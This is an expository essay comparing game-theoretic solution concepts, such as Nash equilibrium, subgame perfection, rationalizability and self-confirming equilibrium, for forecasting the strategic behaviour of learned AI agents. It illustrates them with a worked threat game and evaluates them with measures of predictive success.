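# Which solution concept should be used to predict the strategic behaviour of learned AI agents

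## Games, strategies and situations that are never reached

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several parties, called players, take actions that affect one another. It makes predictions using solution concepts, which are rules that pick out the strategies or outcomes to expect in any game. The best known is Nash equilibrium, and alternatives include rationalizability, subgame perfection and self-confirming equilibrium. Economists developed most of these rules with reasoning people in mind, but the formal language does not depend on that. Bonanno (2015) notes that biologists apply it to non-thinking organisms and computer scientists to artificial agents.

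A learned agent is an AI system whose strategy comes from training rather than from a programmer. Pricing algorithms, poker programs and language models that bargain for a user can all be learned agents. It is an open question which solution concept predicts them. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, Clifton (2020) asked how well classical game theory, or instead behavioural game theory (which studies how people actually play), would predict systems that had trained alongside other agents. Behaviour is hardest to predict in situations that ordinary play never reaches, because observers rarely see it and training rarely corrects it. Yet that behaviour can decide what happens in the situations that players do reach, as a small game of threats shows.

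### A threat game

Clifton describes a game between two players, Threatener and Target. Threatener moves first and chooses whether to make a threat. If it makes no threat, the game ends. If it makes one, Target either gives in or refuses. If Target refuses, Threatener either carries out the threat or drops it.

Each ending gives each player a payoff, a number that measures how good the ending is for that player. With Threatener's payoff listed first, the payoffs are 0, 0 if there is no threat; 5, −5 if Target gives in; −2, −10 if Threatener carries out the threat; and −1, 0 if Threatener drops it. Clifton's payoff table has no entry for a dropped threat because it assumes that threats are credible, so the −1 and 0 were added for this example. The other numbers are Clifton's. With the added payoffs, dropping a threat hurts Threatener slightly, but less than carrying it out would, and does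 not hurt Target.

A game tree is a diagram of such a game. Each point where a player must choose is a decision node, each branch out of it is an action, and each tip is an ending with its payoffs. The threat game has three decision nodes (two for Threatener, one for Target) and four tips.

An analyst can know the rules of an interaction and still get the payoffs wrong. Bonanno uses the word "game" only when the analyst knows how each player ranks the outcomes, and calls a description without those rankings a "game-frame". In his example, two contestants on a television show each choose "split" or "steal" over a prize of $100,000. If both split, they share the money; if only one steals, that one takes all of it; if both steal, neither gets anything. A contestant who cares only about money never does worse by stealing, but a fair-minded one may prefer the equal split, and nobody can tell from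 the rules which kind of contestant is playing. Learned agents present the same problem. Developers know the reward they used in training, but Clifton warns that some trained systems may follow a complex network of decision-making heuristics that a utility function does not easily capture.

### Strategies and what they cover

In the threat game each player sees every earlier move. Often players do not, and game theorists represent this with information sets. An information set is a group of one player's decision nodes where the player knows that play has reached one of them but not which. Bonanno gives the example of his own exams, which he prints on white and pink paper so that neighbours hold different colours. A student tempted to copy does not know whether the two versions differ. The student has two nodes, one for each possibility, but must choose the same action at both because they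 are in the same information set.

A strategy is a full plan, with one action for every information set at which the player could find itself. Threatener's strategy must therefore settle two things, whether to threaten and what to do after a refusal, and it must settle the second even if Threatener never threatens. That leaves four strategies for Threatener and two for Target:

| Threatener's strategy | Target gives in to threats | Target refuses |
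|---|---|---|
| Threaten; carry out after a refusal | 5, −5 | −2, −10 |
| Threaten; drop after a refusal | 5, −5 | −1, 0 |
| Do not threaten; would carry out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Do not threaten; would drop | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Bonanno offers several reasons to distinguish the bottom two rows even though they are identical. Cautious players may want a plan that still works if they make a mistake. A player who hands instructions to a deputy would want them to cover every contingency. One can also read the strategy as the other player's belief about what this player would do. For learned agents, a simpler reason is that the full plan physically exists. A trained policy is a function that returns an action for any observation an experimenter feeds it.

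A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given the other players' strategies or the player's beliefs about them. Suppose that Target faces a threat and believes that Threatener would carry it out with probability *q*. Target's expected payoff is −10*q* from refusing and −5 from giving in, so giving in is the best response whenever *q* is above one half. If Target gives in, both of Threatener's strategies that begin with a threat earn 5, so Threatener is indifferent between them.

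The path of play consists of the situations that players reach when all of them follow their strategies. If Threatener threatens and Target gives in, the path consists of Threatener's opening move and Target's reply. What Threatener's strategy prescribes after a refusal is off-path behaviour, because that situation is never reached. This behaviour doesn't affect Threatener's payoff, but Target gives in only because of what it expects Threatener to do after a refusal. Bonanno gives a commercial version in which a monopolist earning $5 million faces a possible entrant. A price war would leave both firms with nothing, and sharing the market would give each $2 million. An entrant who expects a price war stays out and earns $1 million elsewhere, so the price war never takes place.

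A subgame is a part of the tree that begins at a single decision node, contains everything that follows, and does not split any information set, so one can treat it as a game in its own right. The threat game has three subgames: the whole game, the part that starts with Target's reply, and the part that starts after a refusal, where Threatener alone chooses between −2 and −1.

### What training fixes

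Machine learning researchers usually call a strategy a policy, and Clifton writes it as a function from an agent's observation to its action. Observations take the place of information sets in this formulation, because a policy that depends only on the current observation cannot prescribe different behaviour in two situations that produce the same observation.

Training selects this function by its performance on particular inputs. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes the general approach to prediction problems. The analyst searches a very large class of functions, such as all those a given neural network can express, for the one with the smallest average error on the data. Because the class is so flexible, the chosen function may do well on those data and badly on new data, which is called overfitting. The usual safeguard is to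 hold back some of the data and measure the error there. Liang points out that this error estimates performance on new data from the same distribution, but is not guaranteed to do so for other kinds of input.

In training by trial and error, reward takes the place of prediction error, and the agents' own play generates most of the data. Suppose a Threatener trained only against Targets that gave in. Its policy has an output for the situation after a refusal, but no reward ever depended on that output. If the policy is a table with one entry per situation, that entry keeps its initial value. If it is a neural network, all situations share the same parameters, so adjustments made for other situations will have shifted the output in a direction nobody chose. It can also be unclear which inputs training covered, since a language model that never played the threat game may still have been trained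 on a good deal of text about blackmail.

### Three tests for a forecast

A solution concept used as a forecast has to be judged by whether actual behaviour falls within its prediction, how much behaviour the prediction rules out, and whether the available data could show it to be wrong.

Subgame perfect equilibrium often fails to predict how people play the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Subgame perfect equilibrium predicts that the first player will make the smallest possible offer and the second will accept it. Clifton notes that people typically refuse unfair splits, and that refusing one is equivalent to carrying out the threat in the threat game. Experiments are needed to find out whether learned agents do the same.

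A concept can also score well by predicting very little. Many concepts permit a set of outcomes, and a forecast that permitted all four endings of the threat game would never be wrong. Hildebrand, Laing and Rosenthal discussed predictions of this type, including the prediction that players' strategies will be in equilibrium. They argued that an evaluation has to count precision as well as error, because imprecise predictions are more easily correct. Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, studied a simple score that does this, *m* = *r* − *a*. Here *r* is the hit rate, the share of observations that fall inside the prediction, and *a* is the area, the size of the predicted set relative to all possible outcomes. The forecast that permits everything has *r* = 1 and *a* = 1, so it scores zero.

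Suppose that Target gives in to a threat in 70 percent of plays, there is no threat in 20 percent, and Target refuses in the rest. A concept that predicts only "Target gives in" covers one of the four endings and scores 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45. A looser concept that also allows "no threat" scores less, at 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. Selten also considered (*r* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), which other researchers had used, and on that measure the looser concept scores higher, with 0.80 against 0.60. He gave axioms that single out *r* − *a*, but someone who rejects them need not accept its ranking. The area also depends on whether one counts endings or pairs of strategies, since "no threat" is one of the four endings but results from four of the eight pairs in the table.

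Selten's measure breaks down for concepts with an adjustable parameter. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, explains why: the predictions of such a theory typically trace out something like a curve in the space of possible behaviour, a curve has no area, and so every such theory appears maximally strict however much behaviour it can imitate. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs two other measures. Restrictiveness is, roughly, how badly a model fits made-up behaviour that it ought not to fit. Completeness is the share of the achievable improvement over a naive guess that the model delivers:

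completeness = (error of naive guess − error of model) / (error of naive guess − lowest achievable error)

This matters for several concepts that compete to describe AI agents. In *The Predictive Success of Theories of Strategic Thinking*, Rojo Arjona, Fragiadakis and Kovaliukaite (2019) asked how much of the accuracy of level-k reasoning, in which each player assumes that the others reason one step less, comes merely from its being more permissive. Einsiedler goes further and scores theories with parameter values taken from earlier literature, not tuned to the data at hand. Einsiedler studies choices between lotteries, not games, but the size of the effect is still a warning, because without tuning, expected utility theory kept 85 percent of its completeness and disappointment aversion, a rival theory, kept 3 percent.

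Einsiedler cites Popper's view that the content of a theory lies in what it prohibits. The remaining test is whether the data could contain a violation, because a prohibition is of little use if they could not. Suppose a log records ten thousand plays in which Threatener always threatens and Target always gives in. The log refutes any concept that predicts no threats, but it can't be used to tell whether Threatener would carry out the threat or drop it if Target refused, since both strategies produce the same entries. Only a refusal would separate them. One may occur by accident, or an experimenter may force a deviation by overriding Target's action and then record how Threatener responds. Deployment logs mostly contain what Bonanno calls outcomes, which are only the sequences of actual moves, rather than solutions, which include what players would do in circumstances that do not arise.

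A concept can be just as hard to refute if its payoffs are open to revision. If Threatener does carry out the threat and takes −2 when it could have had −1, a defender of almost any concept can reply that the payoffs were wrong and that this agent must value punishment. That may be true, but an analyst who revises the payoffs after each surprise is no longer forecasting. Learned agents make such revision especially tempting because their payoffs are uncertain to begin with, so the analyst has to fix the payoffs before observing the behaviour.

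### Forecasting and advising

Much of game theory does not try to forecast behaviour. Bonanno describes his book as being about rational and sophisticated players, and he discards equilibria because a rational player would not act that way, which is closer to advice than to prediction. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Halpern (2008) separates the two standards when he calls the Nash equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma "neither normatively nor descriptively reasonable", meaning that it is both poor advice and a poor description.

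A solution concept can give good advice but poor predictions, or the reverse. In another of Bonanno's games, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 10 to a running total, and whoever brings it to 100 or more wins. Reasoning backwards from the end shows that the first player can always win by choosing 1 and then bringing the total to 12, 23, 34 and so on up to 89. This is perfect advice because it works against any opponent, but it would probably fail to predict even the opening move of a game between two beginners. For a learned agent, the accuracy of the prediction would depend on whether the agent had learned the pattern in training. Self-confirming equilibrium, by contrast, allows players to hold false beliefs about situations they never reach. Nobody would advise a player to hold false beliefs, but a forecaster may need a concept that allows for them.

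## What each concept predicts in the same threat game

Most solution concepts assume that each player chooses a best response to its beliefs. In *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs*, Halpern and Moses derive Nash equilibrium, correlated equilibrium, rationalizability and sequential equilibrium from this rule by changing the assumptions about what players believe. The concepts also differ in where the rule applies, and in the threat game this difference alone can reverse the prediction. Some require a best response only at points that play reaches, while others require one at every point in the game.

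As before, the payoffs (Threatener's first) are 0, 0 if there is no threat; 5, −5 if Target gives in; −2, −10 if Threatener carries out the threat; and −1, 0 if Threatener drops it. Target gives in to a threat with probability *g*, and after a refusal, Threatener carries out the threat with probability *q*.

### Nash equilibrium

A profile is a list with one strategy for each player. In van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, a handbook survey, a Nash equilibrium is a profile *s* such that, for every player *i* and every alternative strategy *s*ᵢ′ open to that player,

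*u*ᵢ(*s*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*₋ᵢ, *s*ᵢ′)

Here *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s expected payoff and *s*₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies. Strategies may be mixed, meaning a player picks among its pure strategies with fixed probabilities. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium when mixed strategies are allowed.

In some equilibria, Threatener makes no threat. Threatening and then dropping the threat after a refusal earns Threatener 5*g* − (1 − *g*) = 6*g* − 1, so Threatener gains nothing by threatening when *g* is at most 1/6. Without a threat, Target never has to reply, so any value of *g* is a best response. Every *g* from 0 to 1/6 therefore gives an equilibrium, whatever *q* is.

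Now suppose that Threatener makes a threat with positive probability. If Target sometimes refused, Threatener would always drop the threat after a refusal, because dropping it gives a higher payoff. Target would then do best to refuse every time, and Threatener would have been better off making no threat. So Target must always give in, which is a best response only if *q* is at least 1/2. Threatener then earns 5, and a high *q* does not lower its payoff because Target never refuses.

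Nash equilibrium thus permits two of the four endings, "no threat" and "Target gives in". A carried-out threat cannot happen in any Nash equilibrium of this game.

A threat can still meet a refusal when each player follows a Nash equilibrium. Clifton points out that Threatener may play its part in the equilibrium where Target gives in, while Target plays its part in the equilibrium where nobody threatens, which is to refuse. The traditional argument for Nash equilibrium, which van Damme traces to Nash, does not rule this out. According to that argument, a theory would defeat itself if players knew what it predicted for each of them and one of them could gain by doing something else. But this assumes that the theory gives each player a single recommendation, which Nash equilibrium does not do when a game has several equilibria.

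### Subgame perfection

A subgame perfect equilibrium is a strategy profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In a game where players see all earlier moves, one can find it by backward induction, solving the last decision first and working back to the first.

If Target refuses, Threatener drops the threat, because carrying it out gives Threatener −2 and dropping it gives −1. Target therefore refuses, which gives it 0 instead of the −5 from giving in. Threatener then makes no threat, because a threat would give it −1 and making none gives it 0. The only subgame perfect equilibrium is "do not threaten; would drop" against "refuse".

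This removes the equilibrium in which Target gives in, because that equilibrium requires Threatener to be ready to do something that would hurt itself. Examples like this led game theorists to look for refinements of Nash equilibrium, which keep some Nash equilibria and discard others.

The forecast depends heavily on which actions the analyst includes in the game tree. Clifton notes that a threat becomes credible if Threatener can convince Target that it has removed its own option of dropping the threat. Subgame perfection then predicts that Threatener makes the threat and Target gives in, because Target expects −10 from refusing. A trained policy that always carries out its threats behaves like one without the option to drop them, even if its developers never removed that option. An analyst who computed the equilibrium from the full list of actions would forecast "no threat" and could be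 wrong.

### Two forms of rationalizability

Bernheim and Pearce each introduced rationalizability in 1984. It only requires each player to best respond to some belief about what the others will do. The belief can be wrong, but it must give no weight to strategies that the others could not justify in the same way.

van Damme gives the procedure. Begin with the set *C*⁰ of all pure strategies. Let *C*¹ contain only the strategies that are best responses to some belief about opponents who choose from *C*⁰, let *C*² contain only those that are best responses to some belief about opponents who choose from *C*¹, and so on. The rationalizable strategies are the ones that survive every round.

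In the threat game the first round removes nothing:

- Both strategies without a threat are best responses if Threatener believes that *g* is at most 1/6.
- "Threaten; drop after a refusal" is a best response if Threatener believes that *g* is at least 1/6.
- "Threaten; carry out after a refusal" earns 7*g* − 2. That is less than 6*g* − 1 unless *g* equals 1, so this strategy is a best response only if Threatener is certain that Target will give in.
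- Giving in is a best response if Target believes that a Threatener who threatens is at least as likely to carry out the threat as to drop it. Refusing is a best response if Target believes the reverse.

Since every strategy survives, all four endings are possible. The worst ending for both players arises when Threatener is certain that Target will give in and Target is certain that Threatener would drop the threat. Each plays a best response to its belief, but both beliefs are false, and the players end with −2 and −10.

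The carried-out threat survives only if Threatener is certain that Target will give in, because any doubt makes dropping the threat the better plan. "Threaten; drop" therefore weakly dominates "threaten; carry out", meaning that it never does worse and sometimes does better. Removing weakly dominated strategies round by round gives a much sharper forecast. Once "threaten; carry out" is removed, giving in never does better than refusing and sometimes does worse, so it is removed next. Target then always refuses, and making a threat lowers Threatener's payoff by 1, so only "no threat" remains. Van Damme observes that some best responses are less robust than others, which is one reason to doubt that a rational player might use just any best response.

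Pearce also proposed extensive-form rationalizability, which takes the order of moves into account. It requires a strategy to be a best response at every information set that the strategy itself does not rule out. A player who sees an unexpected move must also, if possible, attribute it to a rational strategy of the opponent.

In the threat game this takes three rounds. The first round eliminates "threaten; carry out", because Target may refuse after a threat, and carrying out the threat is not a best response to a refusal. In the second round, Target can explain a threat only as "threaten; drop", so it refuses. In the third, Threatener foresees the refusal and makes no threat. The strategy "do not threaten; would carry out" survives, because a Threatener who follows it never has to decide whether to carry out a threat.

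The forecast is again "no threat", the same as under subgame perfection. The two concepts do not always agree about unreached situations, however, even when they predict the same path. Bonanno (2021), in *Rational play in games*, discusses an example from Perea. Player 1 can stop at once, which pays 3 to Player 1 and 0 to Player 2, or can enter a second stage in which both choose at the same time. The second stage has these payoffs, with Player 1's first:

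| | Player 2: left | Player 2: middle | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: up | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: down | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 0 |

Backward induction treats the second stage as a new game. Player 2 never does well with "right", so Player 1 prefers "up", and Player 2 answers with "left". Under extensive-form rationalizability, Player 2 infers that Player 1 would give up a sure 3 only for a chance at more. Only "down" could yield more, so Player 2 expects "down" and plays "middle". Both concepts predict that Player 1 stops immediately. They differ only on what Player 2 would do if Player 1 did not stop, so a record of ordinary play could not be used to decide between them.

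### Self-confirming equilibrium

All these concepts except rationalizability in its basic form place some constraint on beliefs about situations that play never reaches, but self-confirming equilibrium places none. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) requires each player's strategy to be a best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs must be correct along the path of play but can be false off it.

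*Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) states this as two conditions. First, each player's strategy must be a best response to the player's beliefs at the information sets that play reaches with positive probability. Second, the player's strategy and beliefs about the other players must together imply the distribution over endings that actually occurs.

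The pair "threaten; drop after a refusal" and "give in" meets both conditions for a self-confirming equilibrium. Threatener expects Target to give in, sees that it does, and earns 5, the most it can get. Target believes that Threatener would carry out the threat with probability of at least 1/2, so giving in is a best response. This belief is false, since this Threatener would always drop the threat, but Target never refuses and so never finds out. The pair is not a Nash equilibrium, because against Threatener's actual strategy Target would earn 0 by refusing instead of −5.

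In the Nash equilibrium where Threatener would carry out the threat, Threatener also makes the threat and Target concedes every time, so an observer cannot tell the two equilibria apart unless a new Target refuses. That Target would lose nothing if Threatener dropped the threat and 10 if Threatener carried it out.

False beliefs can also keep a player from making a threat that would have worked. Suppose Target would give in, but Threatener believes Target would refuse. Threatener makes no threat, so it never discovers its error. This is another self-confirming equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium. Self-confirming equilibrium permits six of the eight pairs of pure strategies, excluding only the two in which Threatener threatens and Target refuses, while Nash equilibrium permits three.

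Whether an outcome is an equilibrium also depends on what players observe. *Strong Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium* (Battigalli and Bordoli, 2022) defines a confirmed belief as one that correctly predicts the player's own observations, which may reveal only part of what happened. If Target could read Threatener's full policy, it would see that Threatener drops its threats, and the first example would no longer be an equilibrium.

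#### When the endings match those of Nash equilibrium

In the threat game, the extra pairs produce no extra endings. The first example becomes a Nash equilibrium if Threatener's off-path action changes from "drop" to "carry out", which is what Target already expects, and this changes nothing on the path. With two players, matching off-path actions to the opponent's beliefs works in general if each player holds a single belief, because only one opponent has beliefs about each player's off-path behaviour.

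With more players, two of them may hold conflicting beliefs about a third. The repair still works if the third player can always tell who departed from the expected path (a game with "observed deviators"), since its response to each departure can then be set separately. The result also assumes that players expect their opponents to act independently of one another. Levine and Fudenberg claimed a more general theorem, but Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample and proved a replacement under a stricter condition. Kamada also showed that the result for games with observed deviators still holds.

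Fudenberg and Kreps used a three-player game to show how the endings can differ. In the version that Bonanno presents, Player 1 either stops or continues, and if Player 1 continues, Player 2 either stops or continues. If both continue, the game ends with payoffs of 1, 1 and 2. If either stops, Player 3 chooses left or right without knowing which of them stopped:

| | Player 3: left | Player 3: right |
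|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stopped | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 1 |
| Player 2 stopped | 0, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose Player 1 believes that Player 3 would choose left, and Player 2 believes that Player 3 would choose right. Each expects to earn 0 by stopping, so both continue and earn 1. Player 3 never moves, so neither player sees evidence against its belief.

No Nash equilibrium produces this ending. Let *r* be the probability that Player 3 would choose right. Player 1 is willing to continue only if 3*r* ≤ 1, so *r* can be at most 1/3. Player 2 is willing to continue only if 3(1 − *r*) ≤ 1, so *r* must be at least 2/3. No value of *r* satisfies both. The ending therefore depends on Players 1 and 2 disagreeing about *r*, and nobody has reason to resolve the disagreement. Bonanno cites Greenberg's remark that Player 3, if asked, would refuse to say what it would do, because it earns the most when the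 other two continue. Fudenberg and Kreps (1995), in *Learning in extensive-form games I. Self-confirming equilibria*, found that such differences in beliefs may persist indefinitely when players see only the path of play.

Differences in belief within one role can add endings even in a two-player game. The definition so far assumes that all players in a role hold the same belief. Dekel and colleagues also mention a heterogeneous version, in which each strategy used within a role can rest on its own belief, and that belief need only fit what a player sees when using the strategy. Suppose half of a large population of Targets refuse threats and the other half give in. The Targets that refuse see Threateners drop their threats, so they keep refusing. The Targets that give in never see what follows a refusal, so they can keep believing that Threateners would carry out their threats. A Threatener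 that always threatens and always drops refused threats earns an average of 6 × 1/2 − 1 = 2, so it continues too. Some threats are therefore refused and then dropped, which no Nash equilibrium of the threat game allows. This pattern would not last if the Targets pooled their records.

#### Adding what players know about payoffs

The main objection to self-confirming equilibrium is that it allows beliefs that a player could rule out with a little reasoning. A Target that knew Threatener's payoffs could work out that Threatener would do worse by carrying out the threat than by dropping it. The concept does not capture players who use information about their opponents' payoffs to predict how those opponents will play (Fudenberg and Kamada, 2015).

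Dekel and colleagues proposed rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium to include such reasoning. It requires players to expect opponents to choose best responses at every information set that the opponents' own strategies leave possible. If Threatener threatens, its strategy leaves a refusal possible, so Target must expect Threatener to drop the threat if refused. Target therefore refuses, which removes "Target gives in" from the forecast and leaves "No threat".

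This concept is deliberately looser than subgame perfection. If Target expects Threatener to make no threat and Threatener makes one anyway, Target may conclude that it was wrong about Threatener's payoffs. The concept therefore does not fix Target's reply to an unexpected threat.

Dekel and colleagues suggested a testable hypothesis that players without information about others' payoffs should settle on some self-confirming equilibrium, while players with that information should settle only on a rationalizable one. For learned agents, the right forecast may therefore depend on whether an agent's inputs or training gave it usable information about its opponent's payoffs.

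### Mistakes and hidden information

In 1975, Selten proposed another way to restrict off-path behaviour. In a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, every player has a small chance of making a mistake at every decision, and each strategy must still be a best response as the chance of mistakes shrinks towards zero. Because mistakes can lead to any part of the game, choices in every part affect expected payoffs.

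Suppose that Target intends to give in but refuses by mistake with probability ε. Threatener earns 5 − 7ε if it carries out the threat after a refusal and 5 − 6ε if it drops it. Dropping is better for every positive ε, so Target should expect Threatener to drop the threat, apart from rare mistakes. Target then refuses on purpose, and Threatener makes no threat. Subgame perfection gives the same forecast. However, the incentive to drop the threat can be tiny. When ε is 0.01, Threatener earns 4.94 by dropping it and 4.93 by carrying it out, and training may not pick up a difference that small.

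Subgame perfection rules out far fewer non-credible threats when players have hidden information, because no subgame can begin at an information set with several nodes. The best action there may depend on which node play has reached, so the player has to form a belief about that.

Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium (1982) makes these beliefs part of the solution. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2023) defines this solution as an assessment, which consists of a strategy profile and a probability distribution over the nodes in each information set. Each player's strategy must be optimal from every information set onwards, given these beliefs and the other players' strategies. The beliefs must also be consistent, meaning that they are the limit of beliefs calculated by Bayes' rule from strategies that give every action positive probability. Sequential and trembling-hand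 perfect equilibrium differ only in games with coincidental payoffs, such as exact ties.

In the original threat game, sequential equilibrium makes the same prediction as subgame perfect equilibrium because each information set has only one node. To add hidden information, suppose that a share *v* of Threateners, less than half, is vengeful and earns 1 from carrying out a threat, while the rest have the usual payoffs. Target sees a threat but not the Threatener's type.

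A vengeful Threatener always threatens, because it gains whether Target gives in or refuses. In equilibrium, ordinary Threateners threaten with probability *v*/(1 − *v*), so Target thinks a threat is equally likely to come from either type and is indifferent between refusing and giving in. Target gives in with probability 1/6, which makes ordinary Threateners indifferent about threatening. If ordinary Threateners never threatened, every threat would come from a vengeful one, Target would give in, and ordinary Threateners would want to threaten. If they always threatened, most threats would be bluffs, Target would refuse, and ordinary Threateners would do better not to threaten.

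If one Threatener in ten is vengeful, then in equilibrium Threatener makes no threat in 80 percent of plays. Target gives in to a threat in about 3.3 percent, and Threatener carries out a threat in 8.3 percent and drops one in another 8.3 percent. All four endings occur, including the two that do not occur in any Nash equilibrium of the original game.

As the share of vengeful Threateners shrinks towards zero, threats disappear, but the probability that Target would give in to one stays at 1/6. Under subgame perfection in the original game, that probability is exactly 0. A very small doubt about payoffs therefore changes Target's off-path reply while leaving the path of play almost unchanged. Dekel and colleagues make a related objection that requiring optimal choices at every information set can exclude an outcome that reappears once payoffs are slightly uncertain. This objection matters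 for learned agents because an analyst rarely knows their payoffs exactly.

Sequential equilibrium has also been criticised for the beliefs it allows. In one of Milchtaich's examples, Player 1 can stay out or enter through one of two doors, and Player 2 sees the entry but not the door. Suppose that Player 1 earns 1 by staying out, 2 by entering if Player 2 responds mildly, and 0 by entering if Player 2 responds harshly. Player 2 does better to respond mildly if Player 1 used the left door and harshly if Player 1 used the right. Sequential equilibrium permits a solution in which Player 1 stays out because Player 2 would assume the right door and respond harshly. But Player 2 has no more reason to assume the right door than the left, and assuming the left would make entry profitable. Milchtaich's agnostic sequential equilibrium rejects this solution because it accepts an off-path action only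 if it is optimal under every consistent belief.

Bonanno objects that consistency also excludes reasonable beliefs. In his example, Player 3 moves only if at least one of two other players has departed from the expected path. If each departs independently with probability 0.01, both have departed in only about 0.5 percent of the cases in which Player 3 moves, and this share falls to zero as mistakes become rarer. Consistency therefore requires Player 3 to believe that only one player departed. But Bonanno argues that a common factor Player 3 cannot observe may have led both to depart. This is easy to imagine when the two players are copies of the same trained model and share a flaw.

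### Leaving some actions unspecified

Agnostic sequential equilibrium can be too strict. If staying out gave Player 1 a payoff above 2 in the door example, Player 1 would stay out whatever Player 2 did. Staying out would still not qualify as a solution under this concept, because neither of Player 2's responses is optimal under every belief. A sensible forecast would be that Player 1 stays out, with Player 2's response left open.

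Milchtaich's *Polyequilibrium* develops a concept that allows this. A polyequilibrium retains a set of strategies for each player and excludes the rest. For every excluded strategy, the player must have a retained strategy that does at least as well against every combination of strategies that the others retain. The forecast is whatever is true of every retained strategy profile. Retaining every strategy always satisfies the definition, but then the forecast rules nothing out.

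In the threat game, one polyequilibrium retains both of Threatener's strategies in which it makes no threat, and has Target refuse. Making a threat would only lower Threatener's payoff, and giving in would not raise Target's. This polyequilibrium predicts that Threatener will make no threat, but doesn't specify what Threatener would do after a refusal.

A polyequilibrium that ends with "Target gives in" has to specify that Threatener would carry out the threat. If Threatener retained both "threaten; carry out" and "threaten; drop", Target could do better against the second by refusing, and none of Target's retained strategies would do as well. Polyequilibrium thus leaves off-path actions open only where the forecast does not depend on them, whereas self-confirming equilibrium permits "Target gives in" even when Threatener would in fact drop the threat.

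Another polyequilibrium retains "do not threaten; would drop" and "threaten; drop" for Threatener and both replies for Target. It predicts only that Threatener will not carry out a threat. This may be enough for someone who mainly cares whether threats are carried out.

A polyequilibrium is subgame perfect if it passes the same test in every subgame. Milchtaich proved that if players see all earlier moves and the game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium, every subgame perfect polyequilibrium contains it. The threat game meets both conditions, so requiring subgame perfection rules out a forecast that Target gives in.

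Polyequilibrium is more useful in large games. In one of Milchtaich's examples, two sellers arrive one after the other in a market where customers lose interest as they wait. A full strategy for the second seller would specify a price for each combination of the first seller's price and the mix of waiting customers. The polyequilibrium specifies only the part that matters, and it supports forecasts in which the first seller charges a given price between 0.4 and 0.5 and the second charges 0.9. A neural network raises the same difficulty, because a forecaster could not write down an action for each of its millions of possible inputs.

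Bonanno would go further and not specify choices at unreached information sets. In the three-player game, Players 1 and 2 act on their beliefs about Player 3, so he asks why a solution must also specify what Player 3 would actually do, and he finds it unclear how one could determine this. His position is reasonable for a theory of rational play but less persuasive for a learned agent, because one can often run the policy in the unreached situation, and a new opponent may bring that situation about.

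### The forecasts side by side

The table shows which endings each concept permits in the original threat game, where players have no hidden types. The last column shows how many of the eight pairs of pure strategies each concept permits.

Nash equilibrium and self-confirming equilibrium permit the same endings when all players in the same role share a belief, so they get the same score on Selten's measure of predictive success if only endings are recorded. In the invented record used earlier, 70 percent of plays end in concession and 20 percent have no threat, and both concepts score 0.40. Every concept that permits only "no threat" scores 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, and rationalizability scores 0.

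| Concept | No threat | Target gives in | Refusal, threat carried out | Refusal, threat dropped | Pairs permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | yes | yes | no | no | 3 |
| Subgame perfect equilibrium | yes | no | no | no | 1 |
| Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium | yes | no | no | no | 1 |
| Sequential equilibrium | yes | no | no | no | 1 |
| Rationalizability | yes | yes | yes | yes | 8 |
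| Extensive-form rationalizability | yes | no | no | no | 2 |
| Self-confirming equilibrium, one belief per role | yes | yes | no | no | 6 |
| Self-confirming equilibrium, several beliefs per role | yes | yes | no | yes | varies |
| Rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium | yes | no | no | no | 4 |
| Polyequilibrium (endings it can single out) | yes | yes | no | no | varies |

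## What agents would have to believe about one another

A solution concept picks out certain combinations of strategies in a game. Epistemic game theory studies what players would have to know or believe for each concept to hold. A forecaster who can tell whether two AI agents meet those conditions has a reason to adopt or reject a concept before seeing them play.

In this literature a player is rational if it chooses whatever gives it the highest expected payoff under its own beliefs, however strange those beliefs are. A fact is mutual knowledge if every player knows it. It is common knowledge if, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

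### Rationality alone

Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, show that common knowledge of the players' rationality implies correlated rationalizability and nothing stronger. Correlated rationalizability lets a player believe that its opponents' choices are correlated, so it can differ from ordinary rationalizability only when a player has more than one opponent.

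Each further round of eliminating dominated strategies corresponds to a further layer of belief. *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2002) states that strategies survive *n* + 1 rounds exactly when they are consistent with players being rational and having *n* layers of certainty about one another's rationality. A strategy is dominated if some alternative, possibly a mixed one, does better whatever the opponents do.

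*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses a game that shows how many layers of belief about the other agent a forecast can require. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7. The lower choice determines the quality of the service. Each agent's payoff is that quality, plus a bonus of 4 if it made the lower choice, or 2 if both chose the same. If both choose 7, each earns 9.

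No belief about the other agent makes 7 a best response. Choosing 6 is better than choosing 7 if the other agent chooses 6 or 7, and equally good otherwise, so 7 could be a best response only for an agent certain that the other will choose 5 or less. But then 5 is at least as good as 7, and better if the other might choose 5. By repeating this argument, we find that 7 could be a best response only for an agent certain that the other will choose 0, but against 0, choosing 7 earns 0 and choosing 0 earns 2. Once 7 is ruled out, the same reasoning rules out 6, then 5, and so on, until only 0 remains after seven rounds.

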